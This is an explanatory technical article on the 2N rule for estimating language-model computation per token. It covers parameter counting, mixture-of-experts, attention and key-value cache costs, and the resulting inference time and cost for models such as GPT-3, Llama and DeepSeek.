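# The 2N rule: how much computation a language model uses per generated token

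## What the rule counts and which parameters enter it

The 2N rule estimates how much arithmetic a language model does when it runs. A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, does about 2N floating-point operations for each token, where N is the number of parameters the token uses. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one, and parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, who wanted to relate a model's quality to its size and the computation used to train it. The corresponding rule for training is 6N operations per token. Both rules are popular because they require only a parameter count, and developers often publish little else about their models.

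A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 0.37 and −1.2. FLOPs measure the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip performs it. The two are easy to confuse in the literature because their abbreviations sometimes differ only in capitalization. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) uses "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate in the same paragraph.

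A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, with no learning. The model processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together in one forward pass, then generates the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each. Pope and colleagues call the work on the prompt "prefill" and the token-by-token generation "decode". Prefill and decode run at very different speeds, but in a standard transformer each token takes the same number of operations in either, excluding attention. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that this is because the number of non-attention operations per token does not depend on the length of the text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 therefore takes about 1,500 × 2N operations.

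### One multiplication and one addition per weight

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices. A vector here is the list of numbers that stands for a token at some point in the model, and a matrix is a rectangular table of weights. Suppose the matrix has 2 rows and 3 columns, and the vector has 3 numbers. The model computes each output number by multiplying each weight in one row by the matching entry of the vector and adding the products: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The 6 weights require 6 multiplications, and counting one addition per product gives 12 operations, or 2 per weight. The exact count is 10, because the first product in each row doesn't need to be added to anything, but for rows of 12,288 weights the difference is only one operation in 24,576.

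A matrix with m rows and n columns holds mn weights, so multiplying by it takes 2mn FLOP. Each weight used in a matrix multiplication for a token requires two FLOP, whatever the matrix is for, so N such weights require 2N. Pope and colleagues give the same reason, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts its accounting from it.

Sources differ in what they count as an operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused step, a multiply-accumulate, and some authors count that step as a single operation, so their figure for the same model is N instead of 2N. Kaplan and colleagues describe the 2N as "add-multiply operations", which a reader could take to mean 2N fused steps, or 4N FLOP, but the heading of their table, FLOPs per token, shows that they count each fused step as two operations. It helps to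 check this first when comparing figures from two sources, because a discrepancy of exactly a factor of two more often comes from the counting convention than from a real difference in computation.

The rule's N comes from that table, which follows one token through the model. In the version below, "width" is the length of the vector that represents a token, "vocabulary" is the number of different tokens the model can process, and "context length" is the number of earlier tokens that the current token can attend to. The formulas assume the standard proportions of the time, with the attention part as wide as the model and the feed-forward part four times as wide. The last column applies the formulas to GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

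| Step | Weights | FLOP per token | GPT-3, FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (vocabulary + context length) × width | 4 × width | 49,000 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × layers × width² | 6 × layers × width² | 87 billion |
| Comparison with earlier tokens | none | 2 × layers × context length × width | depends on context |
| Attention output | layers × width² | 2 × layers × width² | 29 billion |
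| Feed-forward block | 8 × layers × width² | 16 × layers × width² | 232 billion |
| Output matrix | none listed | 2 × width × vocabulary | 1.2 billion |
| Total as Kaplan and colleagues define it | 12 × layers × width² | 24 × layers × width², plus the comparison row | 348 billion, plus the comparison row |

The input embedding turns the token into a vector. In each layer, three square matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value, which attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. Comparing queries with keys uses no weights, but the computation it takes grows with the context. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because their contexts were short relative to the width of their models. A fourth square matrix processes the result of attention, bringing the attention weights to 4 × width². In the feed-forward block, one matrix expands the vector to four times its width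 and another shrinks it back, which adds 8 × width² weights. Each layer therefore has 12 × width² weights, so N = 12 × layers × width². The FLOP column is twice the weight column wherever a weight matrix multiplies a vector.

For GPT-3, the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion non-embedding parameters, which the rule doubles to 348 billion FLOP per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 174.6 billion parameters in total. The difference is 0.62 billion parameters for vocabulary embeddings (50,257 entries of 12,288 numbers each) and 0.03 billion for position embeddings.

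The factor of twelve applies to one layout, and many later models depart from it. Some have three feed-forward matrices instead of two, and some let several attention heads share their keys and values. Each weight still takes two FLOP per token, so for a current model it is safer to start from the published parameter count than from layers and width. The table also omits normalisation, biases and nonlinear functions. The computation they require grows with the width, while that of the matrices grows with its square. In one GPT-3 layer, the matrices take 3.6 billion FLOP per token, while normalising a vector of 12,288 numbers takes tens of thousands.

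### Why training costs 6N

In training, a forward pass produces predictions, which are compared with the real text. A backward pass then goes back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. It takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers from Google DeepMind, derives this factor from the chain rule of calculus. For every matrix, the backward pass needs two matrix products, each as large as the one in the forward pass.

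The backward pass computes two products for each weight. The first is used to find the change to the weight. The computer multiplies the error signal at the weight's output by the number that came in at its input, and adds the product to a total kept across all the tokens in the batch. The second carries the error signal down to the layer below. The computer multiplies each weight by the error at its output, and sums the results to get the error at each input. These steps take two multiplications and two additions per weight, or 4N operations per token. Adding 2N for the forward pass gives a total of 6N.

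Brown and colleagues calculated GPT-3's training computation using 6N operations per token. Multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At 2N operations per token, the same computation would let the finished model process 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. Real training runs may use more than 6N operations per token. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, and 6N does not include this repeated work.

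### Embeddings and the output matrix

Deciding which parameters belong in N is harder. A transformer has a large table at its input and another at its output, each with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The two tables have the same shape but require very different amounts of computation.

At the input, the model only looks up a row of the embedding table. For token number 4,071, it reads row 4,071 and doesn't use the other fifty thousand rows. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) treats the computation as negligible because the lookup requires no matrix-vector product. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several published counts, including one from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla study that instead counts 2 × vocabulary × width operations for the input embedding, as if the model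 multiplied by the whole table.

At the output, the model multiplies the final vector by the whole output matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which it needs to choose the next token. Kaplan and colleagues list this work in their table but leave it out of the total. Porian and colleagues suggest this is because the original models probably used the same matrix for input and output, so excluding the embeddings from the parameter count also excluded the output matrix. Kaplan and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the embeddings. When they were included, a model's performance seemed to depend on its number of layers as well as its size, but when they were excluded, models of different depths fell on a single curve. This is a reason to exclude embeddings when predicting performance, but it doesn't affect how many multiplications a chip carries out.

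Omitting the output matrix matters more for small models. The ratio of its parameters to those in the rest of the model is vocabulary ÷ (12 × layers × width), which shrinks as models get deeper and wider. For GPT-3 the ratio is 0.4%, which is negligible, but in small models the output matrix can account for most of the computation. Porian and colleagues compared the two counts for 16 models with a vocabulary of 50,432. Kaplan's count was 93.5% too low for the smallest model, which has three layers and 5.2 million parameters. It was 42% too low at 57 million parameters, 19% at 221 million and 8.4% at 902 million.

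Leaving out parameters causes an error that changes with model size, so it also distorts any trend fitted across sizes. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows steeply with the training budget, which encouraged developers to build very large models and train them on relatively little text. When Porian and colleagues repeated the analysis on one dataset, the best size grew as the training budget to the power 0.84. Counting the output matrix lowered the exponent to 0.71, and correcting the training settings lowered it the rest of the way to the Chinchilla study's 0.5. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute much of the disagreement to the uncounted parameters. In their fit to the Chinchilla models, embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million, but a negligible share in large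 models.

Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters from now on, which is nearly right for estimating operations. If a model uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its output, the total counts that matrix once, which is correct because it is multiplied only once per token, at the output. If the two matrices are separate, the total also includes the input embedding, which isn't used in matrix multiplication. The definition that Porian and colleagues use fits the 2N rule best, because it counts all the weights used in matrix multiplications, including the output matrix but not the input embedding.

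### Models that use a fraction of their weights

In the models discussed so far, every token passes through every layer's matrices. Many of the largest current models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The model doesn't use the other experts' weights for that token, so N must count only the active parameters, those that take part in the matrix multiplications for one token.

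Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the formula:

active parameters = attention parameters + feed-forward parameters ÷ sparsity + output matrix

Sparsity here is the number of experts divided by the number that are active for a token. Only the feed-forward term shrinks, because every token uses the attention weights and the output matrix in full.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and gives enough dimensions to check these figures. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert that every token uses. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, about 66 million in all, so all the experts together hold 1,551 billion weights. A token uses 6 routed experts and the shared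 one, 7 out of 385, so the sparsity is 55 and the active feed-forward part is 28 billion weights. The output matrix, for a vocabulary of about 128,000, adds 0.9 billion. That leaves about 20 billion for attention, which is consistent with the published dimensions. The matrices that form the queries and process the attention output alone have about 18 billion weights.

The 2N rule then gives 98 billion FLOP per token. Using the headline figure of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give 3.2 trillion FLOP, about 33 times too much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does little more than a quarter of the arithmetic per token, although the experts not used for a given token still take up memory.

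### Lookup tables, shortened prefill and reused layers

A single figure for active parameters is enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash requires two. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), the model activates 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. Its main body has 552 billion parameters, and its lookup tables hold another 196 billion.

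DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two active counts because most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, while generated tokens pass through all 40. In an ordinary transformer, prompt tokens must go through every layer, because later tokens attend to the keys and values computed from them in each layer. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers take their keys and values for the long-range context directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there. Only the last 128 prompt tokens continue, because the upper layers also attend to a short window of recent text and need fresh keys and values for it.

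So the rule needs two values of N, one for prompt tokens and one for generated tokens. A request with 10,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 generated tokens takes 10,000 × 16 billion plus 1,000 × 32 billion FLOP, or 192 trillion. Using 16 billion parameters throughout would give 352 trillion, which is 83% too high. AI agents tend to produce requests like this, with far more prompt tokens than generated ones. Brown and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the GPT-3 paper, where they counted only half the parameters of Google's T5 as active for any one token, because one half of T5 processes the input and the other generates the output.

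The lookup tables raise the same issue as the input embedding, at a much larger scale. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced them under the name Engram. The model takes the last few tokens, turns them into table positions with a fixed formula and fetches the vectors stored there. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does this for the last two, three and four tokens at two points in the network. According to the published dimensions, it fetches 12,288 of the tables' 196 billion numbers per token. N should include the small matrices that process those numbers, but not the tables. Still, when Cheng and colleagues attached tables of up to about 13 billion parameters to a model with 568 million active parameters, its prediction error kept falling as the tables grew, while the number of operations per token stayed the same.

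The rule underestimates computation for models that reuse layers if N counts each stored parameter only once. These models send a token through the same block several times, and each pass uses every weight in the block for another multiplication and addition. Kaplan and colleagues trained one such model, the Universal Transformer, for comparison with their ordinary models. A block of 1 billion weights that runs eight times takes 16 billion FLOP per token, but counting each weight once would give 2 billion. N therefore has to count each weight as many times as it is used. If the number of passes varies from token to token, no single N describes the model, and an estimate has to use the average number of passes.

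## Attention over the context and the key-value cache

The 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones and combining their values, which grows with the length of the text. This work is small for a short question, but it can be many times 2N for an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context.

Each layer splits a new token's query, key and value among several attention heads, which work separately on shorter vectors, usually of about 128 numbers. To score each earlier token, a head multiplies its query by that token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies each earlier token's value by that token's share and adds up the results.

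With 128 numbers per head, scoring one earlier token takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 256 FLOP. Multiplying that token's value vector by its weight and adding the result to the head's output takes another 256. Each head therefore uses 4 × 128 FLOP per earlier token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the same count. Softmax adds only a few operations per score.

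Both numbers in each of these multiplications come from the text, one from the new token and the other from an earlier one, so a parameter count gives no indication of how much of this work there is. Summing over all heads and layers gives a fuller count for a token with t tokens before it:

FLOP per token = 2N + 4 × layers × attention width × t

The attention width is the number of heads times the dimension of each head. In many models it equals the model width, but in some it is much larger. Erdil adds the same term to 2N when estimating the computation needed for long contexts.

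### What the cache saves

The formula assumes that the keys and values of earlier tokens are already available. The model computed them by running those tokens through its layers, which took 2N operations per token. If it didn't store them, it would have to run the whole text again for every new token, and generating one token from a text of t tokens would take about 2N × t operations instead of 2N.

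Transformers avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens by storing them for every layer in a key-value cache. The stored keys and values stay valid as new tokens are added because tokens don't attend to later ones. The model doesn't need to store queries because it uses each one only once.

The rule of 2N per generated token depends on the key-value cache. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a model without a cache would process 1,000 tokens to generate the first token of the answer, 1,001 for the second, and so on up to 1,499 for the last, or 624,750 in total. With a cache it processes 1,499 in total, about 417 times fewer.

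The cache also saves computation between the turns of a conversation. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that keeps the cache after each reply, so a follow-up prompt needs a forward pass only for its own tokens, which still attend to everything before them. In a test with 128,000 tokens of context, the system took 11.5 seconds to produce the first token of an answer when the cache was empty, and 2.1 seconds when it held 90% of the context.

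The key-value cache takes up memory. For each token, an ordinary transformer stores one key and one value per head in every layer. For GPT-3 that is 2 × 96 × 12,288 numbers, or 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. Many later models let several query heads share one key and one value. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, which makes its cache 16 times smaller than it would be without sharing. Sharing doesn't reduce the attention arithmetic, because each query head still computes its own scores and its own weighted sum of the values. The attention width in the formula must therefore be calculated from the query heads.

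### Why some sources have a 2 instead of a 4

Kaplan and colleagues give the attention term as 2 × layers × window × width. The window is the stretch of text that the model trains on at once, 1,024 tokens in most of their runs. During training, a causal mask blocks each token from attending to later ones, so the number of earlier tokens it can attend to ranges from 0 for the first token to 1,023 for the last, and averages about half the window. Attention takes about 4 × layers × width operations for each token attended to, so a coefficient of 2 is right for the average token in a full window, but the last token needs a coefficient of 4.

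*Distillation Scaling Laws* compares the conventions and adopts the 2, because efficient software skips the scores that the mask would block. The Chinchilla study counts 4 times the full window for every token. That fits software that computes all the scores and discards the blocked half, which doubles the chip's work. Kaplan and colleagues also use 2 but don't derive it. Their table has only one row for this work, so they may have counted the scoring over a full window and left out the values, which gives the same coefficient.

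For a generated token, it is safer to calculate the attention term as 4 × layers × attention width × the actual number of earlier tokens. After a prompt of 100,000 tokens, every token of the answer has at least 100,000 tokens before it, and putting that length into Kaplan and colleagues' formula would miss half of the attention computation. When a whole prompt of T tokens is processed from an empty cache, each token has about T/2 tokens before it on average, so the attention term for the prompt adds up to 2 × layers × attention width × T². Doubling the prompt length therefore quadruples the attention computation, while the computation with the weights only doubles.

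### Narrow models leave the rule sooner

In a transformer of the standard shape, 2N is 24 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by this gives

extra share = t ÷ (6 × width)

The number of layers cancels out because each layer adds to both terms in the same proportion, so only the width matters. In a model with a width of 1,024, attention doubles the operations per token at 6,144 tokens of context. In one as wide as GPT-3, this happens at about 74,000. The factor of 6 varies somewhat with the design. How To Scale Your Model gives 8 × width for models with three feed-forward matrices, each four times as wide as the model, because these have more weights per layer but the same amount of attention computation.

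When a model's width is one twelfth of its context window, the average attention term is as large as 2N, so the width has to be several times greater before attention becomes small. Kaplan and colleagues set the threshold too low, considering attention a relatively small part of the total whenever the width exceeds one twelfth of the window. With a window of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 5% to 2N for a model 1,600 wide, but 67% for one of their smallest models, which is 128 wide.

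*Distillation Scaling Laws* lists the error of the 2N rule for 33 models trained on windows of 4,096 tokens. When N counts only non-embedding parameters, 2N is 40% below the full count for the smallest model, which has 103 million parameters, and 7% below for the largest, which has 12.6 billion. The gap comes from attention and the output matrix, and their shares can be calculated from the published model dimensions. Attention accounts for about half of the gap in the smallest model and more than four fifths in the largest.

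These models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so their width grows as the cube root of N. A model with eight times the parameters is twice as wide, and at the same context length attention adds half as large a percentage to its computation per token. When the researchers included terms for attention and the output matrix, the error fell below 0.4% for every model.

### Where attention overtakes the weights

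The context length at which the two terms are equal is 2N divided by the attention FLOP per earlier token. It varies widely among large models:

| Model | 2N, in FLOP | Attention FLOP per earlier token | Terms equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 348 billion | 4.7 million | 74,000 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 billion | 8.3 million | 98,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, if it had ordinary attention | 74 billion | 4.0 million | 18,500 tokens |
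| DeepSeek-V3, as built | 74 billion | 16 million | 4,600 tokens |

GPT-3 stays well below this point because its context holds only 2,048 tokens. At that length, attention adds 9.7 billion FLOP to the 348 billion from the weights, or about 3%, even if every layer attends to the full context. Leaving attention out was reasonable for the models and context lengths of 2020.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Near the end of a full context, attention therefore takes more operations than the weights do. Yang and colleagues ran the model on a prompt of one million tokens. By their count, the weights required 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and attention 4.1 × 10¹⁸, five times as much. The attention figure accounts for the causal mask, with which the average token attends to half a million tokens.

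Their timings show how much the omission can distort an estimate. The prompt took 77 seconds on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 500 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 63% of the maximum. Counting only 2N would give 82 trillion and wrongly suggest that the chips ran at a tenth of their capacity. A prompt of 128,000 tokens took 3.8 seconds, so about eight times as many tokens took 20 times as long. The fuller count predicts a factor of 29. The measured factor was smaller because the chips achieved a lower rate on the shorter prompt.

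With ordinary attention, DeepSeek-V3 would reach the crossover much sooner, at 18,500 tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 61 layers, 128 heads of 128 numbers each, and 37 billion active parameters. Its attention width is therefore 16,384, the same as Llama's, although the model is only 7,168 wide. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic in the feed-forward blocks but not in attention over the context.

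The model's actual design, multi-head latent attention, lowers this further. Instead of a separate key and value for every head, the cache holds one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token and layer, called the latent, and 64 numbers that encode position. These 576 numbers replace 32,768. Weight matrices can rebuild each head's keys and values from the latents, but doing this for every earlier token at every step would take a lot of computation. During decode, the model instead applies the key matrix to the new token's query and compares the result directly with the latents, which gives the same scores. Similarly, it adds up the latents first and then applies the value matrix once, to the sum.

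Each head then works with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, so the arithmetic rises about fourfold. Erdil uses this factor, which puts the crossover near 4,600 tokens. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) also includes the 64 position numbers, which enter the scores but not the sum of values. That raises the factor to 4.25 and lowers the crossover to about 4,400 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the longest context on which DeepSeek tested the model, attention takes nearly 30 times as many operations as the weights, so 2N is no longer even a rough estimate of the arithmetic per generated token. DeepSeek accepted the extra operations in return for a smaller cache, which takes less time to read.

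### Sparse and compressed attention

The formula assumes that every token attends to all earlier tokens, which newer models avoid. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, uses sparse attention. A small component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the main attention reads only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, so its computation per generated token stops growing once the context exceeds that number. The indexer still scans the whole context, but it does much less arithmetic for each earlier token than the main attention does.

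*DeepSeek-V4* adds compression and alternates between two kinds of layer. Layers with compressed sparse attention merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects a fixed number of these entries for attention. If an entry covers m tokens, the indexer's scoring takes about 2 × indexer width × t ÷ m FLOP per layer. Layers with heavily compressed attention merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries, without an indexer. Both kinds of layer also attend to a short window of recent tokens, uncompressed, since nearby words tend to matter most.

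At one million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, needs 10% as many FLOP and 7% as much cache as V3.2. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so the 2N rule would wrongly predict that V4-Pro needs more computation per token at this length.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the remaining growth by sharing work among layers. Some layers build their own compressed entries and select from them. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection, and the rest reuse both. All the indexers in the lower half of the network scan the whole context, but in the upper half only the first one does. It selects the most promising blocks of entries, for example 2,048 blocks of 8, and later indexers search only those 16,384 positions, so the computation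 for each later search stays constant as the text grows.

As a result, the model's decode FLOP per token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens, while those of Llama 3.1 405B rise elevenfold. A constant figure per token again describes a model like V4.1-Flash fairly well over most of this range, though the constant has to include the attention that remains at short lengths.

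### Weighting operations by precision

DeepSeek's figures for these models weight operations by the number of bits they use. Chips can store and multiply numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and usually carry out more operations per second with fewer bits. In its comparison for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. For V4 it reports "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which express the work in 8-bit operations. The 2N rule counts every operation as 1, whatever its format.

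Changing an indexer from 8 bits to 4 halves its weighted compute figure, although the number of multiplications stays the same. V4's indexers run in 4 bits, so some of the reduction in their weighted figure comes from the number format, but DeepSeek attributes most of the improvement over V3.2 to compression and the mix of layers.

Weighting can also make growth look smaller. Suppose a model does 100 units of 8-bit arithmetic at a short context, which count as 50 after weighting. At a long context, its indexers add 50 units of 4-bit arithmetic, which count as 12.5. The weighted total grows by a quarter, but the raw count grows by half. Something similar probably happens in V4.1-Flash, because each layer attends to a limited number of entries and most of the growth comes from 4-bit indexers. Calculating the exact raw count would require a breakdown of the operations by format.

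How much weight to give each operation also depends on the chip. V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, and current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could be a third more efficient at it. That would lower the model's weighted computation per token, but its 2N would still be 98 billion.

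## From operations to time and money

Dividing 2N by a chip's speed greatly underestimates the time per token when a model serves a single user, because the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights. An Nvidia H100, the chip in most of the studies below, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A model with 8 billion parameters does 16 billion FLOP per token, so the division gives 0.016 milliseconds per token, or 62,500 tokens per second. In practice, a single user of such a model on one H100 gets about 200 tokens per second.

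The chip stores the weights in its main memory. The fast storage near its arithmetic units holds only about 50 megabytes, so the chip has to read every weight again for each token. At two bytes per weight, that is 16 gigabytes. The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second from main memory (its memory bandwidth), so the read takes 4.8 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip can't use the same read for the user's next token, because the model needs the current token before it can start on the next.

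### The critical batch size

Other users' tokens can share it. If 100 people are waiting for an answer, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 100. The simplest version of Erdil's model describes this with one formula:

time per step = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2N × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)

The batch size is the number of requests that get a token in the same step. The formula takes the larger of the two times instead of their sum because a chip can read some weights while it calculates with others. The two times are equal at the critical batch size:

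critical batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For 16-bit weights on an H100 this is 303. N cancels out, so a dense model of any size has the same critical batch size on the same chip. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at $2 per hour for the chip, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
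|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 30 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 6,200 | $0.09 |
| 303 | 4.8 ms | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 62 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

A provider can add simultaneous requests at no extra cost until there are 303. Beyond that, each added request slows everyone's answer, and the cost per token stops falling. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a 2023 post, estimates that a provider needs about 144,000 customers to sustain 1,000 simultaneous requests if each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day.

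A provider can also split the weights over several chips, so that each reads only its share. The chips then have to exchange partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes some microseconds however little data it carries. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. For dense models, Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of N. Pope and colleagues' best times for three of Google's PaLM models fit this well, at 4 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. The largest model does about 68 times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest but takes only eight times as long.

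### Cache reads grow with the batch

The table leaves out the key-value cache. Each request has its own cache, and the chip has to read it for every new token, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache traffic per token:

bytes read per token = bytes of weights ÷ batch size + bytes of cache read for one request

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RoofLang*, calculated both terms for four recent models on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips, with 64,000 tokens of context and the largest batch that fits in memory:

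| Model | Active parameters | Batch size | Weights read per token | Cache read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 65,536 | 2 MB | 35 MB |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 4,096 | 182 MB | 268 MB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32,768 | 26 MB | 59 MB |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 8,192 | 184 MB | 1,144 MB |

The cache accounts for most of the traffic in all four. A large cache also fills the memory, which limits the batch and so raises the weight traffic per token. GLM-5.3 has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but reads five times as many bytes per token. In the simulation, V4-Pro generates 3.5 times as many tokens per second as GLM-5.3, and 5.3 times as many at one million tokens of context. These results assume ideal software that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so real systems will be slower.

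With a long enough context, no batch size can keep the arithmetic units busy. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, generating each token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. At $2 per H100-hour, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens, while the 2N operations would cost $0.14 at the chip's peak speed.

### From 2N to dollars

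Meta's Llama 3 70B does 140 billion FLOP per token. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 would generate 7,140 tokens per second, or 25.7 million per hour. At $2 per hour, a million tokens would cost about $0.08, the lowest price possible under the 2N rule for that chip and precision.

Erdil's full model, which adds communication between chips and more realistic hardware speeds, gives $0.52. It assumes eight chips, 127 simultaneous requests and 69 tokens per second for each user. The chips do useful arithmetic at only 15% of their peak rate (their utilisation). One step takes 14.5 milliseconds. Under the model's assumptions, reading the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds and overlaps with the reading. Most of the remaining time is spent on communication.

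The $0.52 figure also depends on the speed of the service. Erdil picks the speed at which customers get the best value, assuming they would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. A provider with more patient customers could use larger batches and charge less.

### Two models in the wrong order

The error varies between models rather than staying at a factor of six or seven, so it doesn't cancel out when comparing them. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, about half as many as Llama 3 70B, so by the 2N rule its tokens should cost about half as much. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens and Llama 3 70B costs $0.27. Both figures are for 8-bit weights, a small draft model to speed up generation, and similar speeds (116 and 107 tokens per second).

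The reason is that the experts a token doesn't use still have to be read for other tokens in the batch. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through 8 of 256 routed experts, or one in 32. If tokens choose experts independently, the share of experts that a batch uses is

1 − (1 − 1/32)^(batch size)

The expected share of experts that the chips read is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100 tokens. At the batch size of 247 in Erdil's estimate, the chips read nearly all the experts, but each expert processes only about eight tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also notes that large batches may load close to the full 671 billion parameters.

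Once a batch uses all the experts, the time spent reading weights depends on the total number of parameters, while the time spent on arithmetic depends on the number of active ones. The critical batch size is therefore about 18 times a dense model's (671 ÷ 37). On H100s that means roughly 5,500 simultaneous requests instead of 303. The caches for those requests also have to fit in memory, so the model needs many chips.

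DeepSeek operates at that scale. In early 2025 it published statistics on its service, which ran on H800s, an export version of the H100. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each server of eight chips generated 14,800 tokens per second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $0.30 per million tokens, far below Erdil's $1.10. But Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. That is about a fifth of the speed in Erdil's estimate. These figures imply about 700 simultaneous requests per server, so eight servers sharing one set of experts would reach the critical batch size.

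The $0.30 excludes the cost of processing prompts. yfgit2012 (2025) puts DeepSeek's total bill at $87,072 a day, for an average of about 227 servers. Dividing that bill by the day's 168 billion generated tokens gives $0.52 per million.

An independent team, LMSYS, did somewhat better. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 22,300 generated tokens per second per server, or $0.20 per million tokens. The 2N operations still used only 10% of the chips' 8-bit peak. Counting attention would raise that figure, because at about 4,600 tokens of context, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes as many operations as the 2N rule counts.

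### The same comparison on real hardware

The research firm SemiAnalysis has measured Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as V3, on Nvidia's H200 with 8-bit numbers, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, Llama processes 3,310 tokens per second per chip while each user receives 38 per second, at $0.10 per million tokens, prompts included. *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI300X* gives 1,942 tokens per second per chip and $0.17 per million tokens for R1, even though its users receive slightly fewer tokens per second (34).

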